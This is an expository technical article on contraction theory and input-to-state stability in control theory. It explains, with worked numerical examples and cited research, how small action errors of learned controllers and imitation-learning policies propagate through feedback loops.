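# Contraction and input-to-state stability as guarantees that small action errors stay small

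## How an action error travels through a feedback loop

Contraction and input-to-state stability are properties from control theory that describe how a feedback system responds to disturbances. In an input-to-state stable system, small disturbances leave the system close to its resting point. In a contracting system, neighbouring trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially. These properties matter for learned controllers, such as neural networks that imitate a human operator, because such controllers make small errors at nearly every step. How far those errors eventually move the system depends partly on their size and partly on how the system responds to them.

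### State, action and closed loop

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers use different words for much the same objects. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) sets out a shared vocabulary. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action u is what the controller does to the system. The dynamics f are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state, and the policy π is the rule that picks an action from the state. The paper's running example is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Its state includes the joint angles, and its actions are the torques at the joints.

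In discrete time, the state x(t) and action u(t) determine the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the sequence of states from a given start is a trajectory. A controller runs in open loop if it applies a fixed list of actions regardless of the state. In closed loop, a policy π computes each action from the current state, and that action affects the next state the policy receives, so x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

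In continuous time, the dynamics instead give the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u). Robots usually combine the two, since a policy issues a new command every fraction of a second while the physical system changes continuously. If the command stays constant between updates and the dynamics are linear, an exact formula converts the continuous system into a discrete one.

An action error e(t) is the difference between the action applied and the action the reference policy would take in the same state. With errors, the loop becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)) + e(t)). The definition compares actions in the same state because, once the system has drifted, a good reference policy acts differently than it would have on the undisturbed path, and that difference is correction, which should not count as error.

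Imperfect learning is an obvious source of action errors, because a network that copies a pilot reproduces the pilot's stick movements only approximately. Motors add noise between the command and the torque. Quantisation, the rounding of a continuous action to one of finitely many values, adds error even to a perfectly fitted policy. Designers accept this error because the transformer networks behind language models predict discrete symbols. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, note that more training data does not remove it. Bins of width 0.02, with the midpoint as the executed value, add an error of up to 0.01 at every step. For learned codebooks, Cao and Xie assume only a small average error along the expert's own trajectories. This is weaker than a bound on every step, since a small average allows rare large errors.

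A faulty observation also causes an action error. If a sensor reports x + d instead of x, the policy takes the action π(x + d), and the error is π(x + d) − π(x). If the policy's output changes by at most L units per unit of input, this error is at most L times the size of d. Sensor noise and motor noise can also occur together. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of policies from the outside, combines three levels of state noise with three levels of action noise in a simulated task called SafetyPointGoal and runs 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations.

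### A loop with one number

Take a system with a single state variable that grows by 10% per step if left alone, and a policy that subtracts a fraction k of the state at each step. With action errors the loop is

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − k x(t) + e(t) = a x(t) + e(t), where a = 1.1 − k.

A policy with k = 0.2 gives a = 0.9, one with k = 0.1 gives a = 1, and no feedback gives a = 1.1. The physical system is the same in all three cases. It starts at 0, where it would stay without errors, so x(t) is the deviation from the intended trajectory. Each error is at most 0.01 in size.

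Writing out the first steps shows the pattern:

x(1) = e(0)

x(2) = a e(0) + e(1)

x(3) = a² e(0) + a e(1) + e(2)

Each error enters at full size, and the loop multiplies it by a at every later step. After t steps, the deviation is at most 0.01 × S, where S = 1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1). Subtracting aS from S cancels every term except 1 and a^t, which leaves (1 − a)S = 1 − a^t. So S = (1 − a^t)/(1 − a) when a ≠ 1. When a = 1, every term in the sum is 1, so S = t.

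| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

For a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the run lasts. A single error of 0.01 at the start contributes about 0.00006 to the deviation at step 50 when a = 0.9, but more than 1 when a = 1.1.

These are worst cases, in which every error has the full size and the same sign. If each error is instead +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical deviation, after 50 steps is 0.023 for a = 0.9, 0.07 for a = 1 and 2.6 for a = 1.1. Cancellation helps a good deal at a = 1, but the deviation at a = 1.1 is still large. It is also unsafe to rely on cancellation. Sensor noise may be independent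 from step to step, but a network that has learned a manoeuvre slightly wrong tends to repeat the mistake in the same direction.

Errors behave the same way in continuous time. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) relies throughout on the comparison lemma: if a quantity v starts at v(0) and satisfies dv/dt ≤ −γv + c with γ > 0, then v(t) ≤ v(0)e^(−γt) + (c/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)). The effect of the initial value decays to zero, and the constant disturbance c contributes at most c/γ. With γ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this limit is again 0.1. The paper treats the error of a learned controller as such a disturbance, so its bound on the long-run deviation is proportional to the learning error.

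### Error per step and deviation of the trajectory

The size of an action error and how much the loop multiplies it need separate evidence. Suppose someone proves that no sensor error within a stated range changes a network's action by more than 0.01. That proof covers only the network. It holds in all three loops above, where the deviation after 50 steps can reach 0.099, 0.5 or 11.6, depending on the loop.

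Making the network more accurate is a poor remedy once a exceeds 1. To keep the deviation under 0.1 with a = 1.1, the error per step must stay below 0.00009 for a run of 50 steps and below 0.000001 for a run of 100. Over ten steps, however, errors of 0.01 per step produce a deviation of only 0.16, which a short task might tolerate.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, distinguish two errors. The on-expert error is the difference between the learned actions and the expert's on the expert's demonstrations, which is what ordinary training reduces. For the trajectory error, they run both policies from the same start and add up the squared distances between the resulting states and actions, capping each step's contribution. Errors compound exponentially when, over T steps, the trajectory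 error is at least on the order of C^T times the on-expert error for some C greater than 1. The stability property they use to counter this, exponential incremental input-to-state stability, is essentially the weighted sum above for many variables, with a factor below 1 in place of a.

Many learned policies for robot arms output a target position, which a proportional-derivative (PD) controller converts to torque. A stiffness term pulls the joint towards the target, and a damping term resists the joint's velocity. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) calculates that if the target error for a single joint is white noise of intensity σ², the long-run variance of the position error is σ² × stiffness / (2 × damping). With damping unchanged, doubling the stiffness therefore doubles the variance, even if the network's predictions are just as accurate.

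Seo's bound on the chance of straying too far from the expert's path depends on the loop's amplification multiplied by the sum of the validation loss (the average squared error on held-out demonstrations) and an allowance for imperfect generalisation. A policy with lower validation loss can therefore have a worse bound if its loop amplifies errors more. Seo set out to explain earlier experiments by Bronars and colleagues, in which soft, heavily damped joints gave more successful runs despite higher validation loss.

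The theory assumes independent errors with mean zero and a linear approximation around the expert's path, so it does not cover a constant offset in the target. When velocity and acceleration are zero in Seo's equation, the position error equals the offset at every stiffness and damping. Retuning the joint therefore does not reduce the error.

*CORE-RL* avoids the mistake of judging the network alone by running the whole system many times. Its threshold for deployment is a 5% failure rate over complete episodes. But a policy may pass because its errors were small or because the loop damped them, and the failure rate alone does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters as soon as the noise or the length of the run changes.

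### From one number to many

A single multiplier a no longer describes the loop when there are several state variables, and when the dynamics are nonlinear, the multiplier varies with the state. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics, captures this variation. In discrete time, it maps a small displacement of the state to the displacement one step later. For x(t+1) = x(t)², the Jacobian is 2x, so a tiny displacement near x = 0.1 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one near x = 3 grows sixfold.

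A matrix norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix with 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 0.9. If the Jacobian's norm stays below some number less than 1 everywhere, the argument for a = 0.9 applies almost unchanged. But a larger norm does not prove that the loop is unstable. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) turns the vector (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), and its norm is about 2.1. It can stretch a vector at first, but applying it repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero, because the diagonal entries of 0.5 determine the long-run behavior.

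The decay is visible in a single step if we measure length differently. A symmetric matrix P is positive definite if xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero vector x, and the square root of xᵀPx then defines a length. If P is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the squared length is x₁² + 100x₂². The vector (0, 1) then has length 10, and its image under the matrix above, (2, 0.5), has length about 5.4. With this definition of length, the matrix shrinks every vector to at most 0.61 of its former length in one step. A contraction metric is a way of measuring length under which the dynamics shrink vectors like this, and it may vary with the state.

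A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the closed loop runs. For a = 0.9, the function x² works because each step without error reduces it to 0.81 of its value, and x₁² + 100x₂² works for the matrix example. Eduardo Sontag, in *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability*, compares the idea to a ball rolling downhill. For a linear loop and a given P, checking the condition means checking one matrix inequality. No general recipe produces a Lyapunov function for nonlinear systems, and Vernade and colleagues describe finding one as hard work that takes skill and experience.

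### Where the ideas come from

Aleksandr Lyapunov developed his theory in 1892 for systems without external input. An action error is an external input, and it can make a Lyapunov function increase again. For example, the function x² is zero at x = 0, but an error of 0.01 makes it positive. Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) to deal with this in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (1989). Under ISS, small inputs keep the state near its equilibrium, and the state returns to equilibrium if the inputs die out. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* lists estimation errors among these inputs.

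ISS measures distance from an equilibrium, which is awkward for a robot that is supposed to keep moving. In *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems*, the usual reference for contraction, Lohmiller and Slotine (1998) instead studied the distance between neighbouring trajectories. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, concludes that a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis already contained most of the results, and that two later mathematicians, Seifert and Opial, seem to have worked without knowing of it. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, trace the theory back further, to Banach's work on fixed points.

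In 2002 David Angeli connected contraction and input-to-state stability (ISS) with incremental ISS, which compares any two trajectories and allows their inputs to differ. Most recent theory of imitation in continuous control starts from some version of incremental ISS. Cao and Xie, for instance, adapt it to random dynamics by comparing two trajectories that receive the same random shocks.

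## Choosing the stability property to require

The choice between ISS, incremental ISS and contraction depends on the task. If the requirement is too weak, a policy can drift away from its expert while the loop still counts as stable. If it is too strong, it excludes ordinary behaviour such as walking.

### The definitions

A class K function is a continuous, strictly increasing function that equals zero at zero, such as 3s or √s. It bounds the size of an effect in terms of the size of its cause. A class KL function β(s, t) also depends on time. For fixed t it is a class K function of s, and for fixed s it decreases to zero as t grows. Examples are 3s·e^(−t) and s/√(1 + s²t), which decays much more slowly.

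A system with its equilibrium at 0 is ISS if some class KL function β and some class K function γ satisfy, for every start and every input u,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u| up to time t).

The gain of a linear system is a single number that describes how much the system can amplify its input. Sontag presents ISS as the generalisation of finite gain to nonlinear systems.

For incremental ISS, take two trajectories x and x′ with inputs u and u′:

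|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u − u′| up to time t).

If 0 is an equilibrium without input, x′ can be the trajectory that stays at 0, and the formula reduces to ISS. Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, designed the incremental definitions to be compatible with ISS in this way. Older work on systems without inputs uses other names, such as Yoshizawa's "extreme stability", which *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes as a forerunner.

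Exponential incremental ISS fixes the shape of both functions. In discrete time, with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, the definition that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) use in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* amounts to

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ Cρ^t |x(0) − x′(0)| + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|, summing over k = 0, …, t − 1.

The one-variable loop with a = 0.9 satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. If the inputs never differ by more than ε, the sum contributes at most Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the run is. Any of these definitions can be applied to a policy by treating the closed loop as the system and the action error as its input.

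### Why ISS does not keep trajectories together

The system dx/dt = −x³ + ux is ISS. When x² exceeds 2|u|, the term −x³ is more than twice the size of ux, so |x| shrinks at a rate of at least |x|³/2. Solving dy/dt = −y³/2 with y(0) = s gives y(t) = s/√(1 + s²t). The state therefore satisfies |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|/√(1 + x(0)²t) + √(2|u|), where |u| is the largest input magnitude up to time t.

With u held at 1, the system becomes dx/dt = x − x³, which has resting points at −1, 0 and 1. Near zero, the term x dominates and pushes the state away from zero. A trajectory from +0.01 passes 0.9 after about 5.3 time units and settles at +1, while one from −0.01 settles at −1. Both satisfy the ISS bound, which allows distances from zero of up to √2 in the long run, but the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 2 under identical inputs. Under incremental ISS, this gap would shrink to zero, because γ(0) = 0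 and β fades with time. For any constant u above zero, however small, trajectories that start on opposite sides of zero end up 2√u apart, no matter how close together they started.

Trajectories can also separate without any input. In *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025) describe a system in the plane that multiplies the length of the state by a factor c < 1 at every step and also rotates it, anticlockwise in the right half-plane and clockwise in the left. Every trajectory approaches the origin, and the system is exponentially ISS. With c = 0.99 and a rotation of 0.1 radians per step, trajectories that start at (0.001, −1) and (−0.001, −1) turn away from each other and are about 1.7 apart after 15 steps. Both still approach the origin, but a robot arm meant to follow one path may hit something on the other.

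### Contraction and Lyapunov functions

Tsukamoto and colleagues show that a contraction metric exists exactly when the system is incrementally exponentially stable, meaning that the gap between any two trajectories under the same input is at most Ce^(−ct) times the initial gap. To derive stability from a metric, they join two trajectories by a path and add up the lengths of its infinitesimal pieces, each of which shrinks over time. For the converse, they build a metric by solving a matrix differential equation along each trajectory. This construction depends on the trajectories, so it proves that a metric exists but doesn't make one easy to find.

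Contraction also yields exponential incremental ISS if the same metric and rate work for every input that can occur, and if changing the input changes dx/dt by at most a constant multiple of the input change. The cubic system fails the first condition because its Jacobian, −3x² + u, is negative for every nonzero x when u = 0 but positive near zero when u = 1. Jouffroy, in *A Simple Extension of Contraction Theory to Study Incremental Stability Properties*, includes the control input explicitly in the definition of contraction.

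Each property can also be described using Lyapunov functions. A continuous-time system is ISS exactly when it has an ISS Lyapunov function, a function V(x) that falls whenever the state is large compared with the input. For the cubic system, V = x²/2 works, since dV/dt = −x⁴ + ux² ≤ −x⁴/2 + u²/2.

Incremental properties need a Lyapunov function of two states. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) proves that a system without inputs is incrementally stable if and only if some function W(t, x₁, x₂) lies between two increasing functions of the distance |x₁ − x₂| and decreases along every pair of trajectories. The theorem allows the dynamics to change with time, unlike Angeli's earlier version. *Incremental stability properties for discrete-time systems* (Tran, Ruffer and Kellett, 2016) uses Lyapunov functions to characterise both incremental stability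 and incremental ISS in discrete time.

Angeli (2009), in *Further Results on Incremental Input-to-State Stability*, studies an integral version of incremental ISS, which bounds the gap between two trajectories using the accumulated difference between their inputs instead of the largest difference. He gives a converse Lyapunov theorem for this property and shows that it implies incremental ISS. The implication is reversed for the non-incremental properties, where ISS implies integral ISS.

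A Lyapunov function of two states is hard to search for because it has twice as many variables as the system. For contraction, the Lyapunov function is always quadratic in a small displacement, so the search is for a matrix M(x) that depends on one state and satisfies a matrix inequality at every state. This is a practical reason to aim for contraction even where incremental ISS would be enough. An explicit two-state function is still useful for some purposes. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) constructs one and uses it to build a finite-state model of a closed loop.

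Four one-variable systems separate the properties:

| System | ISS | Incremental ISS | Exponential incremental ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + u | yes | yes | yes |
| dx/dt = −x³ + u | yes | yes | no |
| dx/dt = −x³ + ux | yes | no | no |
| dx/dt = −x + e^t + u | no | yes | yes |

The last system is a variant of an example from Tsukamoto and colleagues. Its trajectories all approach each other as they go to infinity. Incremental properties keep a policy near its reference but don't ensure that the reference is a good one to follow, so that needs a separate check.

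### Matching the property to the task

ISS is enough for a drone that has to hover at one spot. After a gust it may return by any route, because only its distance from the spot matters.

If the drone must track whatever path an operator draws, any trajectory of the loop may become the reference. An engineer could prove ISS of the tracking error for one path, but would have to repeat the proof for each new path. Incremental ISS covers every path with the same β and γ.

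Imitation needs a slightly weaker property, because the expert's trajectory contains no action errors. Pfrommer and colleagues define *nominal* incremental ISS, in which only one of the two trajectories receives errors. The cubic system has this property. If one trajectory follows dx/dt = −x³ and another also receives errors u(t) through the term ux, the gap between them shrinks whenever its square exceeds about 2.3|u|, so small errors keep it small. The system failed earlier because both trajectories received u = 1. A steady wind acting on both expert and learner could be such a shared input. The nominal property established in still air would then not guarantee that small errors stay small. The rotating system lacks even the nominal property, because its trajectories separate without errors.

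It also matters whose policy is in the loop. If it is the expert's, the relevant errors are those the learner makes in the states it visits, which training on the expert's data does not measure. A related condition in imitation theory, incremental gain stability, limits the sum of the differences between trajectories over the whole run.

#### Global or regional

*A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012) sets out global, regional and local versions of the same definition, which differ in the set of starting states they cover. Global claims are doubtful for real motors because their output is limited. Rüffer and colleagues consider dx/dt = −x with the right-hand side clipped to lie between −1 and 1, as if an actuator had reached its limit. States starting at x = 1,000 and x = 1,001 both fall at speed 1, so the gap between them stays at 1 for 999 time units. The gap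 lasts longer for states that start further out, so no single class KL function bounds it for all starting states.

In another of their examples, the state spirals towards a bounded solution, with an angular speed equal to the square of its distance from that solution. All trajectories converge to this solution, but two that start in the same direction from it, at distances 100 and 100.05, are on opposite sides of it and about 121 apart after half a time unit. Rüffer and colleagues prove that uniform attraction to one bounded solution does imply incremental stability on a closed, bounded set that trajectories never leave. However, the theorem supplies no usable constants, and in the spiral example the constants get worse as the set grows.

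A regional claim is also less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. For dx/dt = t − x, the gap between trajectories shrinks like e^(−t). In the variable y = sinh(2x), the gap eventually grows like e^t, because the trajectories move towards ever larger x, where the change of variables stretches distances more. On a bounded region, a smooth and smoothly invertible change of variables can only alter the constants. However, a regional claim also requires a proof that errors cannot push the state out of the region.

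#### Exponential or slower decay

In the system dx/dt = −x³ + u, a constant error u moves the resting point from 0 to the cube root of u. An error of 0.01 causes a deviation of 0.215, and keeping the deviation under 0.01 requires an error below 0.000001. The system is incrementally ISS, and its gain function γ(s) is in class K, but γ rises so steeply near zero that the guarantee is of little use for small errors.

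The restoring force nearly vanishes close to the target. If the controller adds a term −0.5x, the loop contracts at a rate of at least 0.5, so an action error of 0.01 causes a deviation of at most 0.02. Anyone who needs the deviation to stay proportional to the action error should therefore require exponential incremental ISS, or at least a γ that is linear near zero.

### The objection that contraction is too strong

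Suppose the closed loop follows a rule that does not change with time and contracts on a closed, convex set that trajectories never leave. If x(t) is a trajectory, so is the same motion with a one-second head start. Contraction brings the two together exponentially, so the state moves less and less each second and settles at a point. There is only one such point, because trajectories resting at two different points would never approach each other. The loop cannot have a repeating motion either, because two copies of it half a cycle apart would never converge.

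This rules out a robot that may park at either of two docks and a self-sustained gait, in which the legs and their controller keep up the rhythm without an external clock. With a clock, the rule changes over time, and a contracting loop can follow a periodic reference. But the clock sets the timing, so a robot held back for a moment must then rush to catch up.

A system with two goals can still contract in a separate region around each one. The system dx/dt = x − x³ contracts at a rate of at least 0.47 where x ≥ 0.7 and where x ≤ −0.7, and trajectories that start in either region stay there, so each goal can have its own contraction certificate. No such certificate covers the area around zero, where trajectories split between the two goals.

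Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, address this problem for demonstrations that pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They argue that such demonstrations are incompatible with the classical stability conditions that earlier imitation theory imposed on the expert, and they require stability only around each demonstration. The learner predicts short sequences of feedback controllers, each of which pulls the state back towards the demonstrated path, and a generative model samples the sequences in roughly the proportions found in the data. They add noise to the states during both training and execution so that the probabilities of going left and right change gradually as the state changes.

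This approach needs a source of stabilising controllers, which can be a robot's built-in position control or a calculation that requires a differentiable simulator. The guarantee is also different, because it limits the probability that suitably paired expert and imitator runs differ by more than a chosen tolerance at some step. That limit grows with the number of steps. Two particular trajectories may still separate, with one going left and the other right.

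Block and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane. With feedback controllers and strong noise, a policy trained on one demonstration scored better on average than a policy trained on ten demonstrations with neither, although its results varied widely over the five training runs. Strong noise without the feedback controllers quickly made performance worse, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the local stability.

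For gaits, Tsukamoto and colleagues list transverse contraction among the extensions of the theory. It requires neighbouring trajectories to approach each other in every direction except along the motion. An example is a point that circles the origin at constant angular speed 1 while its radius r obeys dr/dt = r(1 − r²). Near the circle r = 1, differences in radius fade, but differences in phase remain. If an action error makes the point circle 1% too fast, then after 314 time units, or 50 cycles, it is on the opposite side of the circle from its reference. It is still on the right path, which may be enough for a walking robot. A robot that has to hand objects to a partner at fixed times needs a separate mechanism to correct its phase.

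### Stability and the smoothness of value functions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect reward. The value function V(x) is the total reward that the policy collects from state x, usually with less weight on later steps, and the Q-function Q(x, u) is the total if the policy first takes the action u. In a stable loop, similar starting states lead to similar trajectories, and so to similar totals. Simchowitz and colleagues bound the difference for a loop that is exponentially incrementally ISS, where the policy's output changes by at most L per unit change in state and the cost per step changes by at most one unit per unit change in state or action. Changing the first action then changes the total cost by at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the size of the change in action. For the one-variable loop with a = 0.9 and feedback 0.2, this factor is 22 at any horizon.

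Pfrommer and colleagues prove an equivalence, using rewards as test functions to detect whether two trajectories have separated. Each reward must be Hölder continuous, which means that its values at states x and y differ by at most a constant times |x − y|^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The class of rewards must also be sensitive: for any two states x and y, some reward in the class must differ by an amount proportional to |x − y|^α. The class can be small, since for α = 1 it needs only one reward per state variable, equal to that variable.

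The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, a fully observed state, and a deterministic, Lipschitz policy. It fixes a decay profile κ(t) that starts at 1, never increases, and has a finite sum when raised to the power α. Under these assumptions, two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the closed loop is nominally incrementally ISS, meaning that an initial gap s contributes at most a constant times κ(t)s to the gap at time t, and an error ε contributes at most a constant times a fixed power of ε. The second is that, for every reward in the class and every weighting of the time steps with a finite total, the value function is Hölder continuous in the state and the Q-function is Hölder continuous in the action around the policy's action. The second condition also requires the Hölder constant, relative to the total weight, to shrink in line with κ as the weighting shifts towards later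 steps.

Smooth totals can imply stability because we can choose how to weight the steps. If nearly all the weight is on step 50, the value function is approximately the reward at step 50. If this value barely changes between two nearby starting states, for every reward in a sensitive class, the two states reached at step 50 must be close together.

Much of this no longer holds with the fixed discount that reinforcement learning normally uses. A second theorem allows a single non-increasing weighting if the state space is closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, the reward class contains the negative of each reward, and the rewards may change from step to step. If the rewards can't change, the total reward may not reveal instability. For example, in a loop that flips x to −x at every step, the reward x cancels over each pair of steps, so the total is zero from every start even though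 the gap between trajectories never shrinks. Even with changing rewards, a discount of 0.99 per step allows the gap to grow by a factor of up to about 150 over 500 steps when α = 1, because the discount offsets growth at that rate. Equal weights over a fixed number of steps keep the gap bounded for those steps but do not show that it decays.

An agent normally trains on one reward, so a smooth value function for that reward is weak evidence of stability. If the reward is x₁, for instance, the value function does not reflect separation in x₂ unless x₂ later affects x₁. The theorem is more useful for finding failures, because a single admissible reward whose value function jumps between neighbouring states disproves nominal incremental ISS with the stated bounds. Pfrommer and colleagues hope the theorem will help explain training methods that randomise the reward. They only sketch the extension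 to two perturbed trajectories and leave random dynamics and sparse rewards to future work.

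## Testing whether a known closed loop contracts

When the dynamics and the policy are both known, an engineer can test for contraction by writing down the Jacobian of the closed loop, choosing a metric, checking a matrix inequality at every state in the region of interest, and finding the contraction rate from the inequality. Choosing the metric is the hard part, because the inequality can fail in one metric and hold in another for the same loop.

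A two-state system illustrates each step:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u, with the policy u = −2x₂

Without the policy, x₂ grows exponentially. With it, dx₂/dt = −x₂, and both states eventually decay to zero.

### The Jacobian of the closed loop

The action depends on the state, so the Jacobian has to include the policy's derivative. By the chain rule it is

A(x) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

In the example, ∂f/∂x has rows (−1, 4) and (0, 1). The policy adds −2 to the bottom-right entry, so A has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). If the policy is a neural network, automatic differentiation computes ∂π/∂x. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) substitutes the network into the dynamics this way and tests the resulting closed loop.

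A certificate that the expert's loop contracts does not show that the learner's loop does, because a learned policy can match its expert's actions closely and still have very different derivatives. Adding 0.01 sin(300x₂) to the example policy changes the action by at most 0.01 but the slope by up to 3. Near x₂ = 0, the policy's slope rises from −2 to +1, and the loop no longer contracts there. The learner still stays near the expert's trajectory, because the expert's loop contracts and the added term is a small action error.

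### From a squared length to a matrix inequality

Let δ be a tiny displacement between two trajectories. To first order, dδ/dt = Aδ, so its squared length δᵀδ changes at the rate δᵀ(A + Aᵀ)δ. The length therefore grows at a relative rate no greater than the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2.

In the example, the symmetric part has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and its eigenvalues are +1 and −3. The loop fails the test in ordinary distance because one eigenvalue is positive. A displacement in the direction (1, 1) initially grows at rate 1, while one in the direction (1, −1) initially shrinks at rate 3.

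With a metric M, the squared length is V = δᵀMδ. The product rule gives

dV/dt = δᵀ(MA + AᵀM + Ṁ)δ,

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. For the length to shrink at rate c, the squared length must shrink at rate 2c, so dV/dt must be at most −2cV for every δ. This is the contraction inequality:

MA + AᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue.

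Let M = diag(1, 16), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 16. Since M is constant, Ṁ = 0, and the left-hand side has rows (−2 + 2c, 4) and (4, −32 + 32c). A symmetric two-by-two matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when its diagonal entries are at most zero and its determinant is at least zero. The determinant is 64(1 − c)² − 16, so the largest rate that passes is c = 0.5.

A change of units gives the same answer. In the coordinates z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 4x₂, the loop becomes dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₂. The symmetric part of this Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.5 and −1.5, so the ordinary distance between any two trajectories in the new coordinates shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5.

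### Why a stable loop can amplify a deviation at first

Suppose two trajectories of the example differ by 1 in x₂ and not at all in x₁. After time t, they differ by e^(−t) in x₂ and by 4te^(−t) in x₁.

| Time | Ordinary distance | Distance in the metric diag(1, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The difference in x₂ decays from the start, but while it lasts it drives x₁ with a gain of four. Ordinary distance includes the effect on x₁ only after it has happened. The metric counts a unit of x₂ as four units of x₁ from the start, so the later growth in x₁ does not increase the distance.

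A heavier weight on x₂ gives a faster rate. With M = diag(1, m²) and m above 2, the rate is 1 − 2/m, which is 0.9 for m = 20. However, distances in this metric can differ from ordinary distances by a factor of 20, so the guaranteed bound on ordinary distance starts out looser.

Both eigenvalues of A are −1, so this linear loop is stable. In a nonlinear loop, the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, and negative eigenvalues at every state do not guarantee stability. Suppose the Jacobian alternates between A and its transpose, spending one time unit on each. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue −1, yet some displacement grows by a factor of 2.4 every two time units. Each matrix shrinks displacements in some metric, but no single metric works for both. The contraction inequality rules out this growth because displacements must shrink in the same metric M along the whole trajectory, with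 Ṁ accounting for any changes in M.

### Metrics that vary with the state

In the system dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²), the pull towards zero weakens at large distances. At x = 2, the slope A of the right-hand side is +0.12, so neighbouring trajectories there move apart. The system still contracts in the metric M(x) = (1 + x²)². By the chain rule, Ṁ = (dM/dx)(dx/dt) = −4x², and MA + AᵀM = 2(x² − 1). Their sum is −2(1 + x²), or −2M/(1 + x²), so the contraction rate at state x is 1/(1 + x²). On the region |x| ≤ 2, the rate is at least 0.2.

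The metric term is negative because trajectories move inwards, where the same displacement has a smaller metric length. With several states, Ṁ is the sum of the partial derivatives ∂M/∂xᵢ, each multiplied by dxᵢ/dt. Ṁ therefore depends on the direction and speed of motion, so the same metric could make the inequality harder to satisfy in a system whose trajectories move outwards.

A varying metric can also make a system appear to contract when it does not. In the system dx/dt = x with x ≥ 1, the gap between any two trajectories grows like e^t. With M = 1/x⁴, the two terms of the inequality are 2/x⁴ and −4/x⁴, which add up to −2M and suggest contraction at rate 1. This happens because M shrinks faster than the squared displacement grows. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring uniform bounds on the metric, aI ≤ M(x) ≤ bI with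 a > 0. No such a exists here because M approaches zero as x grows. The metric (1 + x²)² on |x| ≤ 2 meets the requirement with a = 1 and b = 25.

### Loops that run in discrete time

In discrete time, a displacement δ becomes Aδ after one step, and the metric moves from M(x) to M(x⁺), where x⁺ is the next state. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the condition

AᵀM(x⁺)A ⪯ ρ²M(x), with ρ below 1.

Each step then multiplies the length of every small displacement by at most ρ. The inequality has no separate metric term because it already uses the metric at both ends of the step.

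Suppose the example policy runs on a computer that updates u every 0.1 time units and holds it constant in between. Solving the equations over one interval gives a step matrix with rows (0.905, 0.361) and (0, 0.895). Its norm in ordinary distance is 1.10, so the test fails again. In the metric diag(1, 16), its norm is 0.946, slightly smaller than the e^(−0.05) = 0.951 that the continuous rate of 0.5 would give over the same interval.

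Longer intervals between updates can destabilise the loop. With an interval of length h, the policy multiplies x₂ by 2 − e^h per update, and this factor falls below −1 once h exceeds about 1.1. The continuous loop passes the test regardless of h, so the engineer needs to test the loop with the update interval it will use.

### The logarithmic norm

The contraction test has an equivalent form that works for other measures of length. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, define the logarithmic norm of a matrix A as

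μ(A) = the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero.

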